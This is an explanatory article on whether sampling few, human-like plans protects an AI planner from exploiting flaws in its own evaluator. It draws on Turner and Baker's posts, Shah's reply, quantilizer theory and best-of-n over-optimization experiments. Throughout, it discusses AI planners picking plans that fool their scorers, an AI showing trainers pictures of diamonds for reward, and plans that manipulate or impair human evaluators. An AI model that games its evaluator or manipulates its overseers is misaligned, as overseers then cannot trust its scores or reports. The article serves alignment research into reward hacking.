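# Do narrow, human-like proposals limit how hard an AI planner pushes on its own evaluator?

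## What is the claim that planners search too narrowly to fool themselves?

A planner is a system, or part of one, that generates possible plans and chooses among them before acting. People and chess programs both do this. To choose, a planner needs a way to score plans in advance, and the scoring is never perfect. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, have long worried that if a very capable planner searches hard enough for the plan with the best score, it may choose one that scores well mainly because of an error in the scoring.

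One reply to this worry is that real planners consider only a handful of plans, most of them ordinary, and pick one. The plans that would badly fool their judgment are strange and rare, so planners seldom consider them. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, made this argument in a series of three posts in late 2022, the first written with Garrett Baker. If the argument holds, much of the older worry applies only to an idealized machine that searches every possible plan, and AI systems that plan more as people do could get by with judgment about as flawed as a person's.

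### A dinner for six

Suppose someone is deciding what to cook for six guests. A lasagna, a curry and a roast chicken come to mind. The cook imagines serving each one, gets a feeling for how the evening would go, and chooses the curry.

Each dish here is a candidate, a plan that the planner generates and evaluates. Lasagna nearly always comes to mind, a soufflé sometimes does, and boiled shoe leather never does. These likelihoods are the proposal distribution, the learned probabilities with which a planner generates each possible plan before any evaluation. The evaluator is whatever scores the candidates, in this case the imagined evening and the feeling attached to it. The search breadth is the number of candidates the planner evaluates for one decision, which here is three.

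The cook's evaluator makes familiar mistakes. A hungry cook overrates heavy food, and a cook who watched a program about Kerala last night overrates curry. The evaluator error is the gap between the score a plan receives and how good the plan really is, which here means how much the guests enjoy the evening. With three candidates, all dishes the cook has made before, the likely result of such errors is a slightly disappointing dinner.

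Now suppose the cook could read every possible recipe, imagine the result of each, and cook whichever seemed best. Some recipes would produce excellent dishes that nobody has ever made. Others would sound delicious but taste awful, or would omit that the sauce has to ferment for a month, or would be so persuasively written that the cook forgot about the guests. The cook would choose the recipe that sounded best, and there is little reason to expect that it would also taste best.

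### The optimizer's curse

In management science, the mild form of this problem is called the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006) studied it in decision analysis, the practice of estimating the value of each option and ranking the options by those estimates. They showed that even when every estimate is right on average, the estimate for the chosen option is too high on average. An option can rank first because it is good or because the analyst overestimated it, and picking the top option favors both. Options that the analyst underestimated are mostly not chosen, so their errors don't offset the overestimates.

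Their paper works through a simple case, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*. Three options are all truly worth zero. The estimates of their value scatter around zero in a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, so none of them is biased. The highest of three such estimates averages 0.85, so a decision maker who picks the option with the highest estimate will on average expect 0.85 and get zero.

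The expected disappointment grows with the number of options and shrinks as their true values get further apart. When one dish is far better than the others, it usually wins on merit, so luck matters less. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction to that paper, replacing some simulated figures affected by an error in their model, but disappointment still shrank as the true values spread out.

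Their remedy is "disciplined skepticism" about the estimates. The analyst starts from a prior, an expectation of how good options of this kind usually are, and pulls each estimate toward it, pulling harder on the noisier ones. This corrects for the disappointment but does less to improve the choice. If all the estimates are equally noisy and share one prior, their ranking stays the same, and the decision maker picks the same option but expects less from it. The remedy also requires the analyst to know roughly how large the errors are. Turner and Baker repeat a warning from earlier alignment writing that a search over a very wide space will find the flaws in the prior and in the noise estimates too.

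### What happens when the search covers everything

Turner and Baker considered the extreme case of the curse, a planner that evaluates every possible plan, meaning every sequence of actions open to it, and executes the one with the highest score. AIXI, a mathematical idealization of a perfectly rational agent, works this way, and theorists often use it because it seems to remove a complication. An extra candidate does no harm if it scores worse than the plans the planner already has, since the planner can ignore it. If it scores better, the planner adopts it, even though the score alone isn't enough to tell whether the plan is better or the evaluator has overrated it.

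In a rich enough space of plans, Turner and Baker argued, the overrated plan wins more or less every time. Their running example is an AI that should produce diamonds, and they tried several evaluators on it:

- A group of humans with greatly enhanced abilities thinks for 5,000 years about how many diamonds a plan would yield and writes down a number. Humans are not secure against every possible influence, so some long sequence of actions exists that impairs the whole group and gets them to stop early and write down something enormous.
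- A model predicts the state of the world 100 years on, and a simple formula counts the diamond crystals in it. A full search can find plans that pile up diamonds just for the day of the count, plans about which the model is badly wrong, and plans that exploit a hole in the formula's definition of a diamond.
- A human-like concept of "diamond" responds to the predicted future, and a stronger response means a higher score. The search then turns up objects that trigger the concept more strongly than any diamond does.

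Turner later added two qualifications. First, the argument concerns plans that the designers could not have specified themselves. An evaluator that gives one exact plan a score of 1 and everything else a score of 0 is perfectly safe to maximize, but its designers must already have had the plan. Second, the risk depends on how many actions the planner can choose from. Turner expects the problem to be mild when there are only a few simple actions, but a space of actions that includes three-paragraph English texts is already large enough for a smart planner to find something seriously harmful in it.

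Within that scope, Turner put about 95% on the claim that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against a planner of comparable intelligence, and about 90% on the same claim for an evaluator that is reasonably smarter than the planner. On that view, hardening the evaluator will fail, and safety has to come from another part of the planner.

### Turner's case for a few ordinary plans

Turner starts with an example in which he is choosing among three research directions for the next month. He happens to be grumpy while thinking about the second, so he rejects it, though he might have ranked it first after more careful reflection. The evaluator error changes his decision, but the result is only that he spends a month on a project that was perhaps not the best of the three. Turner allows that such errors may occasionally lead to a serious mistake, but he does not expect one to kill him.

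A correspondent had objected that we just have to live with the curse, because choosing the option predicted to be best is still the best policy, even for someone who knows the prediction is probably too high. This seems right for a choice among three research directions. Turner (2022) replied in *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* that "A small error is not the same as a maximal error." The strength of the curse depends on which plans the planner considers.

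People don't normally consider the plans that would do real damage. Turner's example is the plan of imagining, in detail, a superintelligence so persuasive that it talks you into building it. Evaluating this plan is itself harmful, because doing so properly means listening to the persuasion. On Turner's account, people are safe from the plan because they never consider it. He then applied the point to an AI that values diamonds. Such an AI would think about things like better methods of synthesis, and these plans are far from the extreme errors that a full search would find. If it worked through the persuasive-superintelligence plan step by step, the plan might well take it over, but nothing would lead it to consider that plan.

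The third post includes pseudocode for such a planner, which Turner presented as preliminary. It runs roughly as follows.

1. The planner starts from an empty plan (do nothing), predicts the consequences, and scores them by how strongly they appeal to its learned sense of diamonds.
2. A generative model, which plays the part of the proposal distribution, samples five modifications to the current plan.
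3. The planner goes through the five, predicts what each modified plan would lead to, and adopts a modification if it beats the current score.
4. It keeps sampling until the generative model can't find an improvement. Then it executes the plan, which may itself consist of running some other kind of search.

(The code contains a slip. It passes the old plan to the predictive model where it should pass the modified one, so that read literally it compares a plan with itself. The comments make the intention clear.)

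This procedure is much more modest than a search over all possible plans. In each round, the planner considers five modifications of an existing plan and accepts a local improvement. Nothing in the code hardens the evaluator against attack. But the limit of five applies only to a single round, and the rounds repeat, each starting from the plan that won the previous one.

### The premises, one at a time

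Turner never laid the argument out as a numbered proof, but it comes apart fairly cleanly:

- Candidates come from a learned distribution. The planner doesn't enumerate plans. It generates the sort of plan that its history has made likely.
- The planner evaluates only a few of them.
- The distribution gives little probability to plans that fool the evaluator.
- Therefore the selection pressure on the evaluator is bounded, and extreme errors rarely decide what the planner does.

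Selection pressure is how far choosing by score shifts the chosen plan away from the proposal distribution. A planner that takes the best of three candidates will do something fairly close to what it would have done by acting on its first idea, and for independent draws, the number of draws alone sets a ceiling on the shift. If only one proposal in a million would fool the evaluator, a planner that draws five has at most a five-in-a-million chance of drawing one that does. A planner that draws several million would, on average, draw a few.

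Besides this claim about the amount of search, Turner made a claim about motive, which the posts develop at greater length. An agent that wants diamonds has no reason to look for plans that trick its own sense of what produces diamonds, while an agent that wants high scores does. The two claims are separate, because a planner with good motives could still find a fooling plan by accident if it searched widely enough, and a planner that wanted high scores could do harm even if it considered only three candidates.

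The premise that candidates come from a learned distribution is close to true by construction for a language model, which generates text from learned probabilities. If the model learned those probabilities mostly from human writing, we would also expect its proposals to be human-like, meaning they resemble what people would think of. Turner's recipe for a diamond-making AI fits this picture because it starts with a pretrained model, one that has already learned from a large body of data. The model is then rewarded for collecting diamonds, so its distribution may start out human-like and then shift by an amount the recipe doesn't specify.

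People plausibly consider only a few candidates, because they run out of time and patience. One reader who commented on the second post said that, in their experience, considering more plans, and more unusual ones, makes you more likely to find a brilliant one but also more likely to find one that fools you into a very bad decision. A planner that searches narrowly gives up some brilliant plans to avoid those bad decisions.

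The claim that fooling plans are improbable is the least well supported. The human analogy backs it only in part, because people do come up with plans that fool their own judgment. Turner thinks of values as "shards", learned influences on decisions that become active in certain situations. In his example, someone has a taste for luxury goods and a wish to help others. The taste for luxury might generate a plan to buy a golden laptop, with an emphasis on how the purchase stimulates the economy and so helps people. This is motivated reasoning, and it is common. Human-like proposals therefore include many small self-deceptions. The analogy supports only the weaker claim that these stay small, or at least within the range that human life has so far survived. Turner also granted that the protection fails when someone hostile controls what the planner sees, since the planner may well then think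 of plans that fool it.

The premises may also not stay true as a planner improves. Turner imagined Nate Soares, then the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment research group, objecting that getting smarter looks a lot like implicitly considering more options, which would bring the curse back. Turner answered that an agent that cared about diamonds would foresee this and decline to get smarter in that way. This answer relies on the agent's self-restraint rather than on the narrowness of its search.

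A commenter on the same post doubted that a planner would keep to its learned distribution, and gave the example of a child who has learned to work hard at school, with habits such as walking away from friends who want to talk about video games before class. A pandemic closes the school, and the child goes to live on a tropical island with a grandmother who bakes cakes all day and never disciplines anyone. The old habits no longer apply. The commenter argued that a child who is any good at pursuing goals would adopt "working hard" as an explicit goal and start making new plans for it in the first week, without waiting for new habits to form. The commenter expected a mature AI to do the same with everything it values, and expected errors in those values to become dangerous at that point. Another commenter replied that the decision to adopt the goal, and the plans that follow from it, would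 still come from the same learned circuits. That seems right, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, because circuits that can produce sensible plans for an island they were never trained on can also produce plans that are unfamiliar in other ways, and the evaluator is untested on those.

### Shah's reply: where did the three plans come from?

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, replied to the second post. He took one of its themes to be that a realistic planner generates perhaps two or three plans and chooses among them, rather than searching over all possible plans. He did not think this in itself makes a planner any safer. It only raises the question of how the planner generated those plans, since presumably they are not random.

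A useful planner can't propose plans at random, because nearly all sequences of actions accomplish nothing. The plans of a capable AI must therefore be, as Shah put it, extremely strongly selected, however the AI thinks internally. If a planner considers three candidates and all three are competent, most of the selection happened before evaluation, in whatever process shaped the generator.

A restaurant menu shows how this can go wrong. A diner who chooses among three dishes has a search breadth of three. But suppose the restaurant has spent years testing dishes and descriptions, keeping the ones people ordered and dropping the rest. The three dishes on the menu are then the survivors of thousands. The diner's own choice adds very little selection pressure, but the restaurant has already selected heavily for dishes that exploit the diner's weakness for food that sounds good.

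Shah's reply challenges the premise that the learned distribution gives little probability to plans that fool the evaluator, since drawing few candidates does not make this true. The other two premises, that the candidates come from this distribution and that there are few of them, may well be true. Drawing few candidates keeps the planner close to its proposal distribution, which helps only if that distribution rarely produces plans that fool the evaluator. Suppose training had gone so badly that half of all proposals fooled the evaluator. Three independent draws would then include at least one such plan seven times out of eight, and the planner would tend to choose it, because a plan that fools the evaluator gets an undeservedly high score.

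Training could push a generator in that direction without anyone intending it. In one of Shah's examples, an AI in training holds a picture of diamonds up to its camera, and its trainers mistake the picture for real diamonds and reward the AI. Shah used the example to show how an AI might learn to value the wrong thing. The reward would presumably also make the AI more likely to propose plans that involve pictures of diamonds.

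Turner and Baker had themselves raised a similar difficulty with quantilizers, which are agents that pick at random from the top-scoring fraction of a base distribution of plans instead of taking the very best plan. They asked which base distribution and which fraction to use, and they doubted that any fraction would be safe if the base distribution treated all plans as equally likely. The argument from narrow search can be read as answering the first question by taking the base distribution to be whatever the planner has learned to propose. Shah asked why that distribution should be a good one.

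Turner responded that a designer could not swap out a planner's generator or evaluator and leave the other alone. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman score plans differently, but they also think of different plans, because they have spent their lives caring about different things. Likewise, an AI whose training rewarded it for diamonds would have a generator tuned to diamonds. It might produce a plan that fools its evaluator by accident, but it would not have learned tricks for doing so. An AI whose training rewarded it for getting high numbers out of an evaluator would have learned such tricks, and would freely propose plans such as studying how the evaluator works.

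This argument is better than the appeal to what people do and don't think of, because it gives a mechanism that would make plans that fool the evaluator rare. It also means their rarity depends entirely on what the training rewarded. Shah agreed that different histories produce different generators. But he answered that anyone who claims one design is safer than another then has to discuss those histories and how they came about, and Turner's posts had mostly discussed how the finished agent is motivated.

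The two also disagreed about how good an evaluator can get. Shah thought that an evaluator need not be perfect as long as the planner can't exploit its errors, and that it could see far more than a finished plan. If the plan is to synthesize a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond, an evaluator that sees only those instructions is easy to fool, but one that also sees the reasoning behind them has a decent chance of working out what the sequence is for. How often a planner's proposals fool its evaluator therefore depends on both the generator and the evaluator, and a generator that is safe with one evaluator may not be safe with a weaker one.

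Shah and Turner disagreed less about narrow search than the length of their exchange suggests. Shah considered replacing the sampling step in Turner's pseudocode with a direct search for the plan that the evaluator scores highest, for instance by gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts a plan in the direction that raises its score. He agreed that this would make the planner more likely to find a plan that fools the evaluator, because it changes which plans the planner considers. His list of ways to make such a system safer includes restricting the planner to plans similar to those the evaluator has had experience with. But he disagreed that a planner's proposals will meet that restriction just because it makes few of them.

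## How much pressure does choosing among n proposals exert?

The simplest planner of the kind Turner described draws n candidates independently from its proposal distribution, scores them, and takes the one with the highest score. This procedure is called best-of-n. Engineers use it with language models by having one model write n answers and a second model score them, then showing the user only the highest-scoring answer. The procedure is simple enough that we can calculate how far it shifts the planner's output from the proposal distribution.

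### The n-fold bound

Let p be the total probability, under the proposal distribution, of plans that would badly fool the evaluator. The planner can choose such a plan only if it has drawn one. The chance that n independent draws include at least one is $1-(1-p)^n$, which is never more than $np$. So the planner chooses a fooling plan with probability at most $np$, even if the evaluator gives every such plan the highest possible score.

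The same ceiling holds for each single plan. Choosing among n candidates makes it at most n times as likely as it was before. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact probability that best-of-n returns a given plan, assuming that no two plans tie. Let $F$ be the chance that a single draw scores no higher than this plan, and $F^-$ the chance that it scores strictly lower. The plan wins when all n draws score no higher than it does and at least one of them is the plan itself, which happens with probability $F^n-(F^-)^n$. This is at most n times the plan's original probability, $F-F^-$, because the nth powers of two numbers between 0 and 1 differ by at most n times as much as the numbers themselves. Only plans near the very top of the ranking become almost n times as likely. With three draws, plans in roughly the bottom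 58% of the distribution become less likely than before.

If one proposal in a million would badly fool the evaluator, the chance of drawing at least one such proposal is at most three in a million with three candidates and one in 10,000 with 100. With a million candidates, the bound $np$ reaches 1 and no longer limits the chance, which is actually about 63%.

The risk also adds up over decisions. A planner that makes 1,000 decisions a day and draws three candidates for each will draw about 1.1 million candidates in a year. If its evaluator always prefers a fooling plan when one comes up, the planner has about a two-in-three chance of choosing at least one within the year. A thousand copies of the same planner would draw a million candidates in eight hours. So drawing few candidates protects a single decision well, but the risk from a widely used AI system depends on the total number that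 all its copies draw.

### How far the whole distribution moves

The n-fold bound limits how much choosing among n proposals can raise any one plan's probability. Researchers more often report the KL divergence, an average measure of how far the new probability distribution has moved from the old one. It is the logarithm of each plan's new probability divided by its old one, averaged over plans drawn from the new distribution. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

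For best-of-n the calculation is short. Give each plan a rank u between 0 and 1, the fraction of the proposal distribution that scores below it. A single draw is equally likely to land at any rank. The highest of n draws lands at rank u with density $nu^{n-1}$, so this is the factor by which the choice changes the probability of a plan at that rank. The average of $\log u$ for the highest of n draws is $-1/n$, and therefore

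$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This gives 0.43 nats for three candidates, 0.81 for five, 3.6 for 100 and 12.8 for a million.

Beirami and colleagues showed that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two possible outputs, each with probability one half. Choosing the best of n draws can at most make the better output certain, so the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to exact when the same output rarely comes up twice among the n draws. This is usually true of long texts, but it may not be true of a person's ideas. If a cook thinks of lasagna nine times out of ten, three independent ideas will all be lasagna nearly three-quarters of the time, leaving the cook nothing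 to choose between.

### How much of the winning score is error

Smith and Winkler's three options all had a true value of zero, so any differences between their scores were error. Real plans differ in value, so a high score partly reflects a plan's true value.

Suppose the true values of the proposals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, and the evaluator adds an independent error with the same spread. The score is the sum of the two, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$. The highest of three draws from a standard bell curve averages 0.85, the highest of 100 averages 2.51, and the highest of a million averages 4.86. Multiplying these averages by $\sqrt{2}$ gives the expected winning scores. Value and error have equal spread, so each accounts for half of the winning score on average. The expected error of the chosen plan is therefore about 0.6 standard deviations with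 three candidates, 1.8 with 100 and 3.4 with a million.

| Candidates (n) | Ceiling on choosing a one-in-a-million plan | KL divergence (nats) | Expected error of the chosen plan (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 in a million | 0.43 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 5 in a million | 0.81 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 1,000,000 | none | 12.8 | 3.4 |

When errors and true values have the same spread, searching more candidates raises the chosen plan's true value and its error equally, on average. The best-scoring of a million candidates is expected to score 6.9 standard deviations above average but to be only 3.4 better in true value, which is still far better than a typical first candidate. A noisier evaluator reduces the gain. If the errors have twice the spread of the true values, error makes up four fifths of the winning score on average, and the best-scoring of 100 candidates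 has an expected error of 4.5 and an expected true value of only 1.1.

In this model, wide search is wasteful at worst. Going from 100 candidates to a million less than doubles the expected error, while the upper bound on the probability of choosing a rare plan that fools the evaluator rises until it gives no protection. Whether wide search is dangerous depends on whether the evaluator's errors roughly follow a bell curve or include a few enormous ones.

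### Quantilizers

Turner expected trained planners to stay near ordinary plans without anyone arranging it. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had earlier proposed building this in deliberately with the quantilizer, which picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of a base distribution of actions. That distribution might, for instance, reflect how likely a person is to take each action. When q is 1, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks toward zero, it approaches a planner that always takes the top-scoring action. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of a system asked to cure cancer. The system could lower cancer rates by making people die of something else first, but people would hardly ever do this, so a quantilizer is unlikely to do it either.

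Taylor proved a bound on the expected harm that a quantilizer's score leaves out, assuming no action's harm is negative. A quantilizer picks no action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times the base distribution's. Picking from the top 10% multiplies the expected harm by at most 10, and picking from the top 1% by at most 100. The same reasoning applies to best-of-n, with n in place of 1/q.

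She also proved that quantilizers are optimal for a designer who wants to guarantee a limit on the expected hidden cost but knows only that the cost is never negative and that its average under the base distribution is acceptable. In the worst case, all of the cost falls on the action whose probability the planner has raised by the largest factor, so the designer has to limit the probability ratio for every action. Under such a limit, the planner gets the highest expected score by raising the best-scoring actions to the limit, one after another, until it has used up all the probability, which is what a quantilizer does. Best-of-n gets a lower expected score under the same limit. With a limit of three, a quantilizer's choice is on average at the 83rd percentile of the base distribution by score, while the best of three draws is at the 75th.

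Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three simple video games and simulations, each with a flawed score. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, while the real aim was to travel without falling. An AI trained to maximize the flawed score leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers trained on human demonstrations did better than the maximizer by the true standard in all three tasks. A quantilizer that used the top 1% of demonstrations also clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. One of those was a pinball game, the only task to which Taylor's guarantee applied. The quantilizers there learned from just 380 recorded games, so they only approximated the distribution in the theorem.

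An author replying to a reader in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, called training quantilizers an open problem. When q, the top fraction of candidates to choose from, is moderate, a planner can roughly approximate a quantilizer by drawing 1,000 candidates from a language model, keeping the best 100, and picking one of those at random. This is impractical when q is one in a billion, because the planner would need billions of draws to find the top fraction. It would have to search for high-scoring plans directly, and something other than sampling would have to keep it within the base distribution.

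### The objection from counting bits

One critic argued that when the base distribution consists of random strategies, a quantilizer is equivalent, up to a constant number of bits, to a perfect optimizer that can output only $\log_2(1/q)$ bits, or about 20 bits when q is one in a million. A strategy that takes k bits to write down makes up roughly $2^{-k}$ of the random strategies, so a quantilizer with q equal to $2^{-k}$ must do about as well as the best k-bit strategy. Conversely, in a long list of randomly generated strategies, one from the top $2^{-k}$ will usually appear within the first few multiples of $2^k$ entries, and its position takes only about k bits to write down. The critic regarded quantilizers as a failure because researchers at MIRI had already considered making an AI safe by restricting its output and weren't satisfied with that approach.

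The reply was that the pressure depends on the base distribution. If a robot is supposed to make coffee, nearly all random motor commands leave it twitching on the floor. A quantilizer over random commands therefore needs an extremely small q to make any coffee, which gives the optimizer many bits to work with. If people instead steer the robot with a joystick and succeed about half the time, a quantilizer that picks from the top quarter of their attempts will do better than they do on average. By the critic's count, this is equivalent to an optimizer that outputs two bits, which select among things people would do anyway.

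The reply seems right, and it quantifies Shah's point about where a planner's competence comes from. Choosing among three candidates supplies at most 1.6 bits of selection. The rest of the planner's competence comes from the learning that shaped the proposal distribution, and limiting search breadth does not limit that learning.

Another reader asked what a human base distribution would look like. A very accurate model of a person might predict the person's actions with near certainty, leaving a quantilizer nothing to choose from. One answer is that people often don't take an option because it never occurred to them, rather than because they judged it bad. A useful base distribution would then include the plans a person might easily have thought of.

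### When the base distribution is already bad

Shah objected that the n-fold bound is only a multiple of the risk already present in the proposals. If 1% of a planner's proposals fool its evaluator, there is still a 1% chance that a single proposal will.

A base distribution can also look harmless because large benefits and large harms cancel out. Suppose that half of all ordinary plans have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100, so that the average is zero. If the harmful half scores higher, a quantilizer with q of one half will cause a harm of 100 every time. Taylor's bound still holds, because it counts only harms, and the average harm has doubled from 50 to 100. But a designer who had checked only that people's plans are fine on average would get no warning. MIRI notes this weakness, and Carey proved more generally that if the hidden part of a plan's value can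 be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, plain imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee.

### When the harm lies in a combination of decisions

Adding up the risk over many decisions works when each harmful plan is harmful by itself, but sometimes only the combination is harmful. In Taylor's example, an AI buys or sells one share of a stock every minute. Another computer records each sale as a 1 and each purchase as a 0, and after a million minutes it runs the recording as a program, which could be a hostile AI. Each trade is ordinary and has a probability of one half under the base distribution, so making it certain only doubles its probability. But a million doublings take the whole sequence from practically impossible to certain.

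When a planner picks the best of n candidates at each of T separate decisions, it can make a sequence of choices up to $n^T$ times as likely as it would be under the proposals alone. With three candidates at each of 20 decisions, that limit is about 3.5 billion. If the planner instead draws three complete 20-step plans and picks one, the limit is three. The larger limit is a worst case, because the evaluator would have to favor the harmful pattern at nearly every step. Independent errors wouldn't do that, but a consistent bias might. The same multiplication can occur when a planner revises a single plan over many rounds.

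### Why a cap on KL divergence is weaker

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a language model's outputs, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Training then pushes the language model toward outputs that the reward model scores highly. Developers often try to limit how far this training moves the language model by penalizing its KL divergence from the original model.

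KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small while a few plans become enormously more likely. Choosing the best of three produces a KL divergence of at most 0.43 nats and makes a one-in-a-million class of plans at most three times as likely. A different procedure with the same KL divergence could raise that class's probability to about 4.4%, roughly 15,000 times the maximum under best-of-three. At 3.6 nats, the limit for best-of-100, it could reach about 31%. A cap on the probability ratio also caps KL divergence, since the average logarithm of the ratio can't exceed the largest one, but a cap on KL divergence doesn't cap the ratio.

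Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when scores are heavy-tailed, the average score can rise by any amount while the KL divergence from the original distribution stays as close to zero as one likes. Scores are heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme score shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The proof takes all the outcomes that score above a very high threshold t and raises their total probability to c/t. Since each scores at least t, together they add at least about c to the average.

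For example, suppose the chance of a score above t is $1/t^3$, so scores above 1,000 have a probability of one in a billion. Raising that probability to one in 100 increases the average score by about 15 and produces a KL divergence of 0.15 nats, less than choosing the best of three does. Raising the probability of scores above a million to one in 100,000 also increases the average by about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. The first change multiplies the probability of the extreme scores by ten million, and the second multiplies it by ten trillion. If those scores come from evaluator error, the planner gains nothing of value, and a KL penalty does little to discourage either change. Best-of-n with a small n can't produce such a shift, because it would have to multiply probabilities by millions.

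Heavy-tailed errors also remove the benefit of best-of-n search when true values are not heavy-tailed, because a very high score then almost always comes from one huge error. When value and error both follow bell curves, a very high score usually reflects some of each. Kwa and colleagues proved that if value and error are independent and the tail of the errors is sufficiently heavier, the expected value of plans scoring above a threshold falls back to the ordinary average as the threshold rises. A quantilizer picks at random from the plans above a threshold, so under these conditions one with a tiny q would do about as well as its base distribution. If the errors are sufficiently light-tailed and true value has no upper limit, the expected value instead keeps growing.

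Their theorem shows that harmful low-KL solutions exist, though training may not find them. A score with an upper limit rules them out. To look for heavy tails in practice, they used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 texts generated by the language model Llama 7B-chat, and the scores looked roughly normal. Scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. An adversarial search found high-scoring strings, but Llama was so unlikely to write them that producing the best one just 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of over 13 nats, more than choosing the best of a million proposals. Doing so would raise the average reward by only a few hundredths.

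Light tails are only reassuring if the errors are also independent of the true value, and Kwa and colleagues thought that this assumption probably fails in practice. They gave an example in which true values follow a standard bell curve and the evaluator is unbiased for every plan. It scores very good and very bad plans perfectly, but for plans within one standard deviation of the average, it adds an error with a standard deviation of two. A score of 10 then requires either a plan that is truly 10 standard deviations above average or a mediocre plan with an error of about 4.5 times the usual size. The mediocre plan is vastly more common. However hard the planner selects, the expected value of the chosen plan therefore only approaches one standard deviation above average, even though no error is heavy-tailed and none is biased. (The paper gives this limit as zero, but the best of the mediocre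 plans need the smallest errors to reach a very high score, so they are the ones that win.)

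## What happens in experiments when the choice is widened?

In the bell-curve model above, a wide search was wasteful at worst, but in experiments with language models it often leads to worse answers. When a learned evaluator picks one answer out of n, the quality of its pick tends to rise with n for a while and then fall. Past the peak, higher scores go with worse answers, which researchers call over-optimization. Turner's argument holds only if a planner with three or five candidates is on the rising part of the curve.

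### A model standing in for the truth

To find the peak, researchers must know how good each chosen answer really is, and human ratings for so many answers are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns) as the truth. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller evaluators, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those comparisons to predict its preferences. A language model then wrote n answers to each prompt, a small evaluator picked one, and the gold model scored the pick.

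The gold score rose at first and later fell. Gao and colleagues fitted one curve for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here R is the improvement in gold score, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β are constants that depend on the evaluator and the method. The first formula, chosen from data with up to 1,000 candidates, then predicted the results with up to 60,000.

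The best-of-n curve is a parabola, so quality returns to the original model's level at twice the peak's distance, which means four times the KL divergence. KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so if quality peaks at 100 candidates, it doesn't fall back to the original level until about five million. On the same curve, a planner that picks the best of three candidates gets 57% of the peak improvement and stays far from the decline.

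Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to over-optimize them. Best-of-n stays close to the original model because every candidate comes from it, while each reinforcement learning step starts from the model the previous step produced. The same KL divergence therefore doesn't indicate the same pressure under the two methods. They looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them by the evaluator's score, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier, and it didn't raise the gold score at any given divergence.

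Larger evaluators and more training comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the evaluators did little better than chance. When the language model had 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This slightly supports Turner's position, since over-optimization began no sooner with a better source of proposals. But Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, and they thought their models were too weak to manipulate an evaluator deliberately.

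One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The answer that a weak evaluator with 12 million parameters scored highest was a sponge out of 10 answers, a tornado out of 100, and a pothole out of 30,000. The gold model scored the pothole higher than the sponge. It evidently has flaws too, which an experiment can't reveal if it treats the gold model's scores as the truth.

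Independent bell-curve errors can't explain the fall in the gold score. Gao and colleagues thought the main reason was that a wide choice includes answers unlike those the evaluator learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the evaluator would give high scores to extremely long answers, even ones far longer than is useful.

### When quality has to fall

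As n grows, best-of-n returns answers from a smaller and smaller top fraction of the evaluator's ranking. Quality must eventually fall if those answers are worse than the planner's average result at some smaller n, but it need not fall if they really are the best answers.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) argued in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that expected quality changes direction at most once as n increases, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They state this for any bounded measure of true quality, but it also requires that true quality itself change direction at most once from the bottom to the top of the evaluator's ranking. If good and bad stretches alternate near the top, expected quality can change direction several times.

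In their toy example, the truly best answers sit at about the 92nd percentile of the evaluator's ranking, and the answers at the very top are worthless. On a scale where the best possible answer scores 1, a single draw averages 0.19 and the highest-ranked of three averages 0.42. Average quality peaks at 0.68 with only 12 or 13 candidates and is back to 0.19 with 156.

Khalaf and colleagues also proposed a method called HedgeTune for finding the best n. Adding a candidate makes answers near the top of the ranking more likely and all others less likely. The dividing line is at rank $e^{-1/n}$, so at three candidates the top 28% gain and at 100 only the top 1% do. HedgeTune looks for the n at which the gain and the loss in true quality cancel:

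$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0,$$

where r(u) is the true quality of an answer at rank u. To solve this, someone has to supply true scores for a sample of answers, perhaps from a better evaluator that costs too much to use every time. A planner with nothing but its own evaluator can't work out where to stop.

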